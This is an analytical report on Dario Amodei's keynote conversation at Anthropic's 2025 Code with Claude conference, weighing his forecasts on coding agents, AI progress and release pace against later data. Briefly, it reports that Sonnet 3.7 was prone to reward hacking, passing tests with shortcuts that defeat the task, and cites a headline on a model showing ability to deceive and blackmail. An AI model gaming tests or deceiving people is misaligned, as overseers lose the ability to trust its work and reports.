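# Dario Amodei's keynote conversation at Code with Claude, May 2025

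## The conference, the two new models and the record of what was said

On 22 May 2025 the AI company Anthropic held Code with Claude, its first conference for software developers, in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, released two new versions of Claude, the company's family of language models, in the morning keynote. He returned to the stage at the end of the keynote to answer questions from Mike Krieger, the chief product officer. In this keynote conversation, which lasted about twenty minutes, Amodei discussed agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results), the pace of AI progress, safety and medicine. He forecast that the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear in 2026.

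Amodei is a former biologist who founded Anthropic in 2021 with others who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Goldman and Nolan (2025) report in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* that the founders thought OpenAI was putting speed and scale ahead of safety and governance. Krieger co-founded Instagram and later Artifact, an AI news app, and had just completed a year at Anthropic.

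Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.4 billion earlier in 2025, about a fifth of OpenAI's $300 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning current sales projected over a year, grew from nearly $1 billion in December 2024 to about $3 billion at the end of May, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025). Most of the increase came from selling models as a service to other companies. Code generation was a key driver, so the programmers at the conference were more or less Anthropic's customers. Consumers mattered much less, and in April Claude's web traffic was about 2% of ChatGPT's.

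Anthropic (2025) announced the conference on 3 April as a hands-on day about practical uses of its models and tools. The company gave no reason for the date, which fell in the same week as two other developer conferences, Microsoft Build and Google I/O. Both of those also focused heavily on agents, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic advances with Claude 4, APIs, MCP highlight a move upstack*. Anthropic was competing with Microsoft and Google for the same developers, so it may have chosen the date for commercial reasons, but this is only a guess. The venue, the Midway, had room for 500 people, and Anthropic picked them at random from those who applied, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Every attendee received three free months of the company's most expensive subscription plan.

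### The order of the keynote

The best source for the morning's timings is the running commentary that Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, typed from the audience. *Live blog* (Willison, 2025) records Krieger on stage at 9:29 and Amodei joining him at 9:33. Amodei promised to be brief, released both models "as of exactly this moment", described them for about six minutes and left.

Krieger then spent about eighteen minutes on new features of the API, which developers use to call Claude from their own programs. At 9:58 Cat Wu, a product manager, took over to demonstrate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Michael Gerstenhaber, who ran the API platform, followed at 10:08. Mario Rodriguez, the chief product officer of the code-hosting site GitHub, came on at 10:14 and said that GitHub's Copilot assistant now offered both new models. Amodei returned at 10:24 and was giving his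 last answer at 10:42. The keynote was over by 10:43, though Anthropic had scheduled it to run until 11:00.

Krieger asked eleven questions in the closing conversation, in this order:

1. What excited Amodei most about the Claude 4 models, and how did they change his view of what the next twelve months could bring?
2. How did Claude 4 fit the path in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay on the good that powerful AI could do?
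3. Had any moment in testing made this model feel different?
4. Which parts of software engineering would AI take over, and what would become more important?
5. Would bigger models or smarter architectures win, and was pre-training (the first, large-scale training on data) dead, or still the main thing, relative to post-training (the later training that shapes how a model reasons and behaves)?
6. Why does it matter that a model can manage its own memory on long tasks?
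7. How can safety and capability advance together, as in Amodei's "race to the top", his name for competition in which safer practice by one company pushes others to match it?
8. How do machine intelligence and interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model computes by examining its internals, develop together?
9. When would the first billion-dollar company with one human employee appear?
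10. What advice did he have for people building with Claude over the next year?
11. What was he most excited about for the coming year, and for the next five?

Two of the eleven were about safety and took up about four of the twenty minutes. None were about the system card (Anthropic's report on the new models' tests and risks) or ASL-3 (the stricter protections under which it released Opus 4).

Krieger worked for the man he was interviewing, and joked that the session was like their regular one-on-one meeting with an audience. He asked no adversarial questions. When Amodei answered the question about the one-employee company with only "2026", Krieger said he absolutely bought it and moved on. He introduced the "race to the top" as an idea that had helped bring him to Anthropic. The conversation is therefore good evidence of what Amodei wanted developers to hear, but not of how well his views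 withstand challenge. Krieger has since changed jobs. According to *Live blog* (Willison, 2026), written at the following year's conference, he co-leads a unit named Anthropic Labs and Ami Vora has his old post.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Opus is Anthropic's larger and more capable line of models, and Sonnet is its mid-sized line. Amodei said the company had designed Opus 4 especially for coding and agents. He described Sonnet 4 as leaner and more narrowly focused, and as a straightforward improvement on its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, at the same cost. Users had complained that Sonnet 3.7 did more than they asked and was prone to reward hacking, which means passing a task's test with a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Anthropic reported in its launch post that the new models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts on tasks where they are especially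 likely.

Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Opus 4 cost $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million of output, and Sonnet 4 cost $3 and $15. Subscribers got both models, while free users got only Sonnet. Each model can answer almost at once or use "extended thinking", in which it writes out intermediate reasoning first. This release added the ability to use a tool, such as web search, partway through that reasoning and then continue with the result. Willison thought this was a big deal, and also that Anthropic was catching up, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had worked that way for a couple of months.

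The headline scores came from two tests of practical programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, writes a change, and succeeds if the project's tests pass. Terminal-bench gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands into a terminal, and checks the outcome automatically.

On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%, a difference of one problem in 500. Anthropic ran this test without extended thinking and gave the models only a command line and a file editor. It also published scores of 79.4% for Opus and 80.2% for Sonnet from a procedure that used more computation. The model made several attempts at each problem, Anthropic's software discarded any that broke tests already visible in the project, and a separate scoring model chose among the rest. Anthropic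 claimed the lead over its rivals on SWE-bench Verified, although the OpenAI scores in its comparison covered only 477 of the 500 problems. On Terminal-bench, Opus 4 scored 43.2%.

Sonnet had therefore tied with Opus, which cost five times as much, on the most widely quoted coding benchmark of the day. Amodei acknowledged on stage that Sonnet did just as well as Opus on some coding benchmarks, and said the benchmarks did not do Opus full justice. He may well have been right, since the benchmark's problems are short compared with the work Anthropic was selling Opus for. But the case for Opus therefore rested largely on customers' reports, including one of a seven-hour coding run.

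By June 2026 another Anthropic model, Fable 5, had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the second test, according to R&D World (2026). The SWE-bench Verified score now means less than it would have in 2025. OpenAI, which published the test in August 2024, said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it no longer recommends the test because it is increasingly contaminated (models have seen its material in training). Anthropic has also dropped the test from the benchmark table on its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a far stronger model than Opus 4 that costs a little over half as much.

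### Agents, Claude Code and MCP

Much of the morning was about agents. At 9:44 Willison observed that Krieger had not defined the word and did not seem about to. An agent works in a loop. A person gives the model a goal, and the model requests a tool, say to open a file or run a command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the output. The model reads that output and chooses its next step, and this repeats until the model treats the task as finished or a person steps in. An agent that writes a faulty function can therefore run it, read the error message and try again, whereas a chatbot leaves the programmer to discover the fault. Agentic coding is software work done this way, with little step-by-step direction.

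Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding product, had been a research preview and became generally available on the day of the keynote. It works in the terminal, and Anthropic added extensions that show its proposed edits inside two popular families of code editor, as well as a way to invoke it from a GitHub discussion.

In her demonstration, Wu asked Claude Code to add tables to Excalidraw, an open-source whiteboard program whose users had been requesting them since 2022. Working from one prompt, the agent drew up a to-do list, explored the existing code, wrote the feature and its tests, and revised its work until the tests passed. Wu showed the 90-minute run sped up and said the same job would have taken days by hand. The table worked on screen, but nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the code, and Willison noticed that the company had not submitted it to the Excalidraw project.

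An agent can use only the tools and data it is connected to. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for making these connections. Without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate connection between each AI application and each tool. With MCP, the owner of a calendar or a database writes one small program, known as a server, that describes what the tool can do and accepts requests in a fixed format. Any application that supports the standard can use it. Gerstenhaber said the community had already built more than 3,000 such integrations. The new feature that day was a connector in Anthropic's API that let developers link Claude to a remote MCP server without writing the connecting code.

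### The record and its gaps

Anthropic streamed the keynote, and the video is the final authority on who said what. The fullest text is Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*, a machine-generated transcript that is accurate enough for following the argument but needs care when quoted. The software rendered the music before the event as several minutes of "Hey, hey, hey", and it turned SWE-bench into "Sweetbench" and Claude Code into "Quad Code". In the fifth question, the transcript has Krieger contrasting bigger models with "smaller" architectures, but Willison heard him contrast size with smartness. Most of Krieger's product talk is missing because the text breaks off mid-word and resumes many minutes later. The closing conversation has no comparable gap.

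A worse problem is that the transcript labels every line "Speaker A". Context usually shows who is talking, since one man asks questions and the other answers, but the two also traded anecdotes and finished each other's jokes. One remark, about using MCP to control laboratory equipment, continues directly from a story about an Anthropic hackathon that seems to be Krieger's. This suggests that Krieger made the remark, but Constellation Research credited the idea to Amodei. Only the video could confirm who said it.

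Willison's live blog shows who said what, but it is a hurried paraphrase, and he typed the last half hour of it on a phone after the venue's wireless network failed. He recorded none of the answers between 10:33 and 10:38, when Amodei was speaking about the race to the top and interpretability, so the live blog can't be used to check the transcript of the safety discussion. His one entry about Amodei and interpretability, at 9:51, falls in the middle of Krieger's product talk, so Krieger was probably describing Amodei's views. Constellation Research adds a little to the record by quoting Amodei on his surprise at how quickly the industry adopted MCP.

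Press coverage adds another kind of confusion, because Amodei also spoke to journalists that day. A photograph in Trends MENA's *Anthropic’s Claude AI gets smarter — and mischievious* shows him at a press conference with Krieger and the company's head of communications. Some of the day's most quotable lines come from these press sessions, including Amodei's warning that testing will not be enough once models become powerful enough to threaten humanity, which Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) places in "a separate session". The phrase "race to the top" in Goldman and Nolan's article comes from Gerstenhaber. The news agency AFP, in a report that ran as eNCA's *Anthropic touts improved Claude AI models*, said Amodei opened the event by calling Opus 4 "the best coding model in the world". Those words are in Anthropic's written announcement, but neither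 the transcript nor Willison records him saying them on stage, where he introduced the models by saying he was "not one to hype things up".

The distinction between what Amodei said on stage and what he told journalists matters most for his remarks about work. On stage he told developers that they would each come to manage a fleet of agents, and that human involvement would stay important for quality control. He told journalists, but not the developers in the hall, that "everything humans do is eventually going to be done by AI systems", according to another AFP report, eNCA's *Anthropic's Claude AI gets smarter -- and mischievious*. He was speaking of the long term, so both statements can be true.

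## What he said about coding agents

Krieger asked which parts of software engineering AI would take over, and said people inside Anthropic had been asking the same question. Amodei described four stages. In the first, AI works as autocomplete, suggesting the next few words or lines as a programmer types. In the second, "vibe coding", a person asks for code in conversation and the model writes it. In the third, a person gives an agent a whole job, and Amodei expected Claude Code to go further in that direction. In the fourth, one developer assigns different work to each agent in a fleet, and people still check that the agents did the right things and got the details right.

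Amodei gave no date in that answer. But when Krieger asked at the end what excited him about the coming year, Amodei named agent fleets again, so it is fair to check the forecast against events in 2026.

### Yegge's six waves

Amodei credited this picture to Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer and blogger who had visited Anthropic, and said Yegge had perhaps explained it better than he could. Yegge's *Revenge of the junior developer* divides programming into six overlapping waves: writing code by hand, code completion (2023), chat (2024), coding agents (first half of 2025), clusters of agents working in parallel (second half of 2025) and fleets of agents (2026). Yegge estimated that each wave from chat onwards was about five times as productive as the one before, but gave no measurements.

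In Yegge's version, a developer could run a hundred agents or more through supervisory agents. Each supervisor runs a group of coding agents, nudges the ones that get stuck, and calls in the developer only when it can't solve a problem. On stage, Amodei described a simpler arrangement in which the developer tells each agent what to do. He also treated "vibe coding" as a stage that agents would replace, while Yegge used the term for any work in which the AI writes the code.

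Much of Yegge's essay was about money. He estimated that one agent used $10 to $12 of tokens an hour and was worth about as much as a junior developer, provided someone kept it busy. A developer running five at once would spend roughly $100,000 a year on tokens. He said the agents of early 2025 could handle only small to medium tasks and needed careful supervision. He expected fleets of agents by early 2026 "at the latest", but said all his dates might slip by six months.

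Yegge had a commercial interest in the forecast. He worked for Sourcegraph, which sells AI coding tools, and Anthropic quoted Sourcegraph's praise for Sonnet 4 in its launch post. His agreement with Amodei is therefore weaker evidence than a disinterested engineer's would be.

### How an agent keeps going on a long task

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a job lasting hours produces more than that. Amodei compared the solution to the way he writes notes while thinking and consults them later, because not everything fits on one scratch pad. An agent with access to files can do the same. It reasons about the task, takes an action, reads the result, and saves whatever it will need to a file, which it later opens to continue the work. Saving and loading are actions like any others it takes between stretches of reasoning.

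His example was Opus 4 playing Pokémon Red with access to local files. The model wrote itself a "Navigation Guide" and used its notes to play better. Without such notes, a model may have to work out a route again once the route is no longer in its context. Krieger added two examples. In one, Claude Code kept a to-do list, adding tasks as it thought of them and crossing off those that no longer mattered. In the other, a reviewer watched the model hit an outside service's rate limit, reason that this was probably the problem, and try another approach.

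Anthropic said that Opus 4 dramatically outperformed its earlier models at this kind of memory, but its launch post gave no score and no comparison of the same model with and without notes. Amodei himself said only that memory was "presumably" useful for things other than Pokémon. It makes sense that notes would help an agent, but in May 2025 there was little evidence of how much. An agent that saves a mistaken note may also keep relying on it.

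Cat Wu applied the same method to ordinary software in her Excalidraw demonstration. She asked for tables with custom dimensions, drag-to-resize and all the program's existing styling options. She gave the agent permission to edit files, run the project's automatic checks and open a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the project) without asking her each time. When the agent finished, Wu made a three-by-three table, moved and resized it, changed its border and typed in some cells. She then tagged Claude on the pull request and asked it to update the documentation, which it did.

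This was Amodei's third stage, a single dispatched agent, with light human quality control. The agent's code passed new tests that the agent had written itself, and Wu checked only what an audience could see in about a minute. A maintainer would also want to know whether the new code was readable and whether it broke anything elsewhere.

### The claim about six or seven hours

When he introduced Opus 4, Amodei said customers had found it could do tasks on its own that take humans "up to six or seven hours". Anthropic's launch post had a similar number, but for how long the model ran rather than how long a person would need. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, had used Opus 4 to refactor an open-source project (restructure its code without changing what it does), and the model had run independently for seven hours.

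An agent's running time can differ greatly from the time a person would need for the same work. Wu's agent ran for 90 minutes on a job that she described variously as hours and days of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. By that rule, a successful seven-hour run would match several days of human work. But an agent can also run for seven hours without making progress. Amodei named no customers, so he may have had the Rakuten job in mind and changed the unit, or he may have been thinking of other customers.

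METR's time horizon measures the human-time version of the claim. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR (2026) published these estimates in January, using both its original tasks and an enlarged set:

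| Model | Original estimate, minutes (confidence interval) | Revised estimate, minutes (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | not re-estimated |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| OpenAI o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Opus 4's horizon was therefore well under two hours, and even the top of the revised interval is below three hours. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, did slightly better, but the intervals overlap too much to say which model was ahead.

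This doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because he said "up to", and a model with a 100-minute horizon will complete some six-hour tasks. But a developer who took him to mean that Opus 4 could handle a typical six-hour job would have been disappointed most of the time. METR's tasks also differ from most work in having clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its testers start without background knowledge, so a job that takes them two hours might take someone who knows the code much less.

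The models soon caught up with the claim. Opus 4.5, which METR added to its results in December 2025, had a revised horizon of over five hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results, which used much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is more than twenty times the horizon of Opus 4, which was released eighteen months earlier.

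The trend is more certain than any single time horizon in it. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

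### Whether agents made developers faster

As evidence on productivity, Amodei said that some of Anthropic's most senior engineers were surprised by how much more productive Opus 4 had made them. He also recalled a colleague exclaiming that the model had completed an extremely hard performance-engineering task on the first attempt, though Amodei admitted that he hadn't understood the details.

A trial METR was running at the time shows why such impressions need checking. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers worked on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the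 code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared average completion times with and without AI, so a result of −50% would mean AI had halved the time.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

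The trial did not measure Opus 4, which came out near the end of the study period. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and they knew their projects well, which left less for an AI to add. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings. But Anthropic's senior engineers were also experienced people working on familiar code. The trial shows that such people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so the engineers' surprise is weak evidence.

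In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because AI had become so popular that the experiment was becoming unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Task times were hard to measure too, because developers often did something else while an agent worked.

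By May 2026, respondents to a survey by METR (2026) put the median gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and the gain in speed at 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Amodei's claim seems likely to be true of the agents of 2026, but nobody has established that it was true of Opus 4 at its release.

### Fleets in 2026

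Anthropic disclosed in its filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) report. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

However, the volume of code is a poor measure of output. Becker and colleagues had pointed out that AI can make code longer without making it do more. A separate METR study estimated that AI had sped up AI progress at Anthropic by perhaps a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is a large effect, but much smaller than 45.

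Writing code is also different from deciding what to write. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives Anthropic's own estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. At both companies, AI writes most of the code while people still direct most of the work, which is close to what Amodei described.

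None of these figures measures how many agents a typical developer runs, and outside the AI companies, fleets of agents seem to be arriving later than predicted. Yegge built Gas Town, his own system for coordinating agents, so the technology arrived roughly on his schedule. But in *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode*, a conference talk that spring, Yegge (2026) said that almost no organisation was ready for fleets. He blamed hiring freezes, departments that work in isolation, and a mismatch in trust between senior and junior engineers.

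Developers managing a fleet of agents also still have to do quality control, deciding which work is worth doing and whether the result is good enough. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

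### Cybersecurity as a coding task

Amodei also said he was increasingly excited about cybersecurity. He considered it one of the more difficult parts of coding and thought models were "maybe finally hitting the threshold". Agents are likely to do well at finding flaws because they can read far more code than a person and can often confirm a suspected flaw by attacking a test copy of the program.

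Amodei was right about AI finding software vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Fixing has been slower. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Someone has to confirm each report, write a change that breaks nothing else and get users to install it, and much of this work falls to maintainers outside the company that ran the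 agent. A large organisation can move faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

### The role left to developers

Amodei's remark to journalists about AI eventually doing everything humans do doesn't contradict what he said on stage, because he never told the developers that their role in quality control would be permanent.

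Krieger's remarks are harder to reconcile with the press session. He told the audience that "the future isn't about AI doing human work", and that the change was about augmenting human creativity, not replacing it. If Amodei's long-term view is right, that is true only for a while. The developers, many of whom had decades of work ahead of them, heard the comforting part of the company's view. Amodei did concede in his last answer that nobody knew what the developer's role would be once software became very cheap to make.

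Yegge was blunter about jobs in the essay Amodei recommended. He argued that companies would need to find the money for all those tokens, and that only one department made sense to cut. He expected senior developers who refused to use AI to lose out, since juniors were cheaper and were adopting it faster. One director had told him about a developer who circulated a slide deck on why the team should abandon AI altogether. But Yegge also predicted plenty of jobs, because he thought far more people would end up creating software.

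Willison, who was in the audience, was hopeful for a similar reason. He expected cheaper software to send demand for developers' skills "through the roof". Other developers have found the change harder, and *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, an O'Reilly interview with Yegge, covers their grief and denial as well as the addictive pull of running many agents at once. A participant in METR's second experiment felt some of that pull, comparing going back to the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

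## Why he expected progress to speed up, and how his forecasts fared

Amodei's picture of agent fleets depended on models improving quickly, and he explained why he expected this when Krieger asked whether pre-training was dead. He said Claude 4 had benefited from advances in both pre-training and post-training, and he expected more of both. He also said Anthropic would keep scaling up. He called these multiple sources of exponential growth that would compound, which was why he thought "all of this is going to go very fast".

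### How the gains multiply

Scaling laws are measured regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power, data and parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) used in training. Amodei co-wrote the 2020 paper that made them famous. Performance is usually measured by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In its simplest form the law is loss = a × C^(−b), where C is the computing power and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measured results. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. Amodei was claiming that larger training runs still produced the improvement that these laws predict.

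As an example with made-up growth rates, suppose that each year a company triples its training compute, better pre-training methods double what each unit of compute achieves, and better post-training doubles it again. Since 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, next year's model is as good as one trained with this year's methods and 12 times this year's compute. After two years the factor is 144, but only 16 if the company doesn't add compute.

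The example assumes that none of the three gains stalls. It also assumes that they are independent: a method that doubles efficiency in a small training run also doubles it in a huge one, and better pre-training doesn't reduce the gain from post-training.

Even if all of that holds, the argument explains fast progress but not accelerating progress. Three constant rates multiply into a higher constant rate, twelvefold every year. For progress to speed up, at least one of the rates has to rise, perhaps because AI does more of the research. Amodei didn't make that further argument on stage, but he did say time scales were compressing. He compared working in AI to leaving Earth on a spaceship near the speed of light, where each day on board brings two days of news from home, then three as the ship accelerates.

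He also admitted that model development feels much less orderly than the curves. Early versions frustrate the people testing them, and then the model seems to come together at the last moment, even though the training process is uniform. He could find no point where this happened on the curve for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks). "I don't know why," he said. One of his guesses was that staff get used to a model and learn how to prompt it. If so, part of the apparent improvement comes from the users' skill.

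### Which gains mattered most

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The operation count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

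Spending on scale still continued. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the money presumably went to experiments and running models for customers, since most of the finished models needed relatively small training runs.

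Kaplan's data also support Amodei's claim that post-training was a separate source of growth. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149.

An outside estimate supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about sixfold a year, a faster rate than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

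The assumption of independence has held up less well. Many new methods help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, some of the gains from better methods would disappear too. Davidson guesses that the effect is small at the scales over which companies measure their progress.

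Research also needs compute to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% after allowing for the extra compute. The underlying evidence is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

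### Whether progress sped up

Progress did speed up, but the clearest change came before the keynote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Its later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which learn during post-training to work through a problem before answering.

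The blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025. On this account, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once and then followed a straight line. If that is right, both companies got a large one-off gain from the same change in training, not the continual acceleration of Amodei's spaceship comparison.

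Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, seemed to some people to be the start of faster progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up after falling behind on the index, or may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger.

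As of October 2026, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help is keeping the rate of progress steady.

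Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that "exponential" only means something on a scale where each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, and nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Amodei was right that progress would be fast, but whether it has kept accelerating depends partly on the index used to measure it.

### A new model every three months, then two, then one

Amodei told developers that the wait for the next model was three months and would probably fall to two months and then one. He gave no dates. Anthropic's announcements give these release dates for the models it made generally available over the following eleven months:

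| Model | Release date | Days since previous release | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | – | minor version |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | new generation |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | minor version |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | minor version |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 16 | minor version |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 40 | minor version |
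| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | minor version |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 12 | minor version |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 58 | minor version |

The forecast looks good if every release counts, since the average gap after Claude 4 was 47 days. But Anthropic sells several sizes of model, and staggering their releases shortens the gaps without making any one of them improve faster. Successive Opus versions came 75, 111, 73 and 70 days apart. By 5 December 2026, at least three more had come out (4.8, 5 and 5.5), after an average wait of at most 78 days each. New generations have come much less often, with Fable 5 arriving about a year after Claude 4. Developers still waited more than two months for a better version of the same model, so the interval had not fallen to one month.

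### Peers in "a year or two"

Amodei said he liked Yegge's essay partly because somebody else was now repeating "the mantra" that models would be "basically peers to us" within a year or two. That puts the deadline between May 2026 and May 2027. He didn't define "peer", and whether the forecast proves right depends heavily on the definition.

The forecast has done well on clearly specified technical work. Agents can now complete week-long tasks, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

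But a peer also needs good judgment. At the May 2026 conference, Amodei said progress was slower on the parts of software engineering that are hard to verify, such as design quality and security review, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve*. In September, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's own measurements was still at 0%. He expects people to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. By December 2026, with five months of the forecast left, models were peers to developers at writing code but not yet at the whole job.

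### The one-person, billion-dollar company

Amodei named 2026 as the year of the first billion-dollar company with one human employee. Neither Sozai's transcript of the keynote nor Willison's live blog includes a percentage for his confidence, so if he gave the often-repeated figure of 70 to 80%, he gave it elsewhere.

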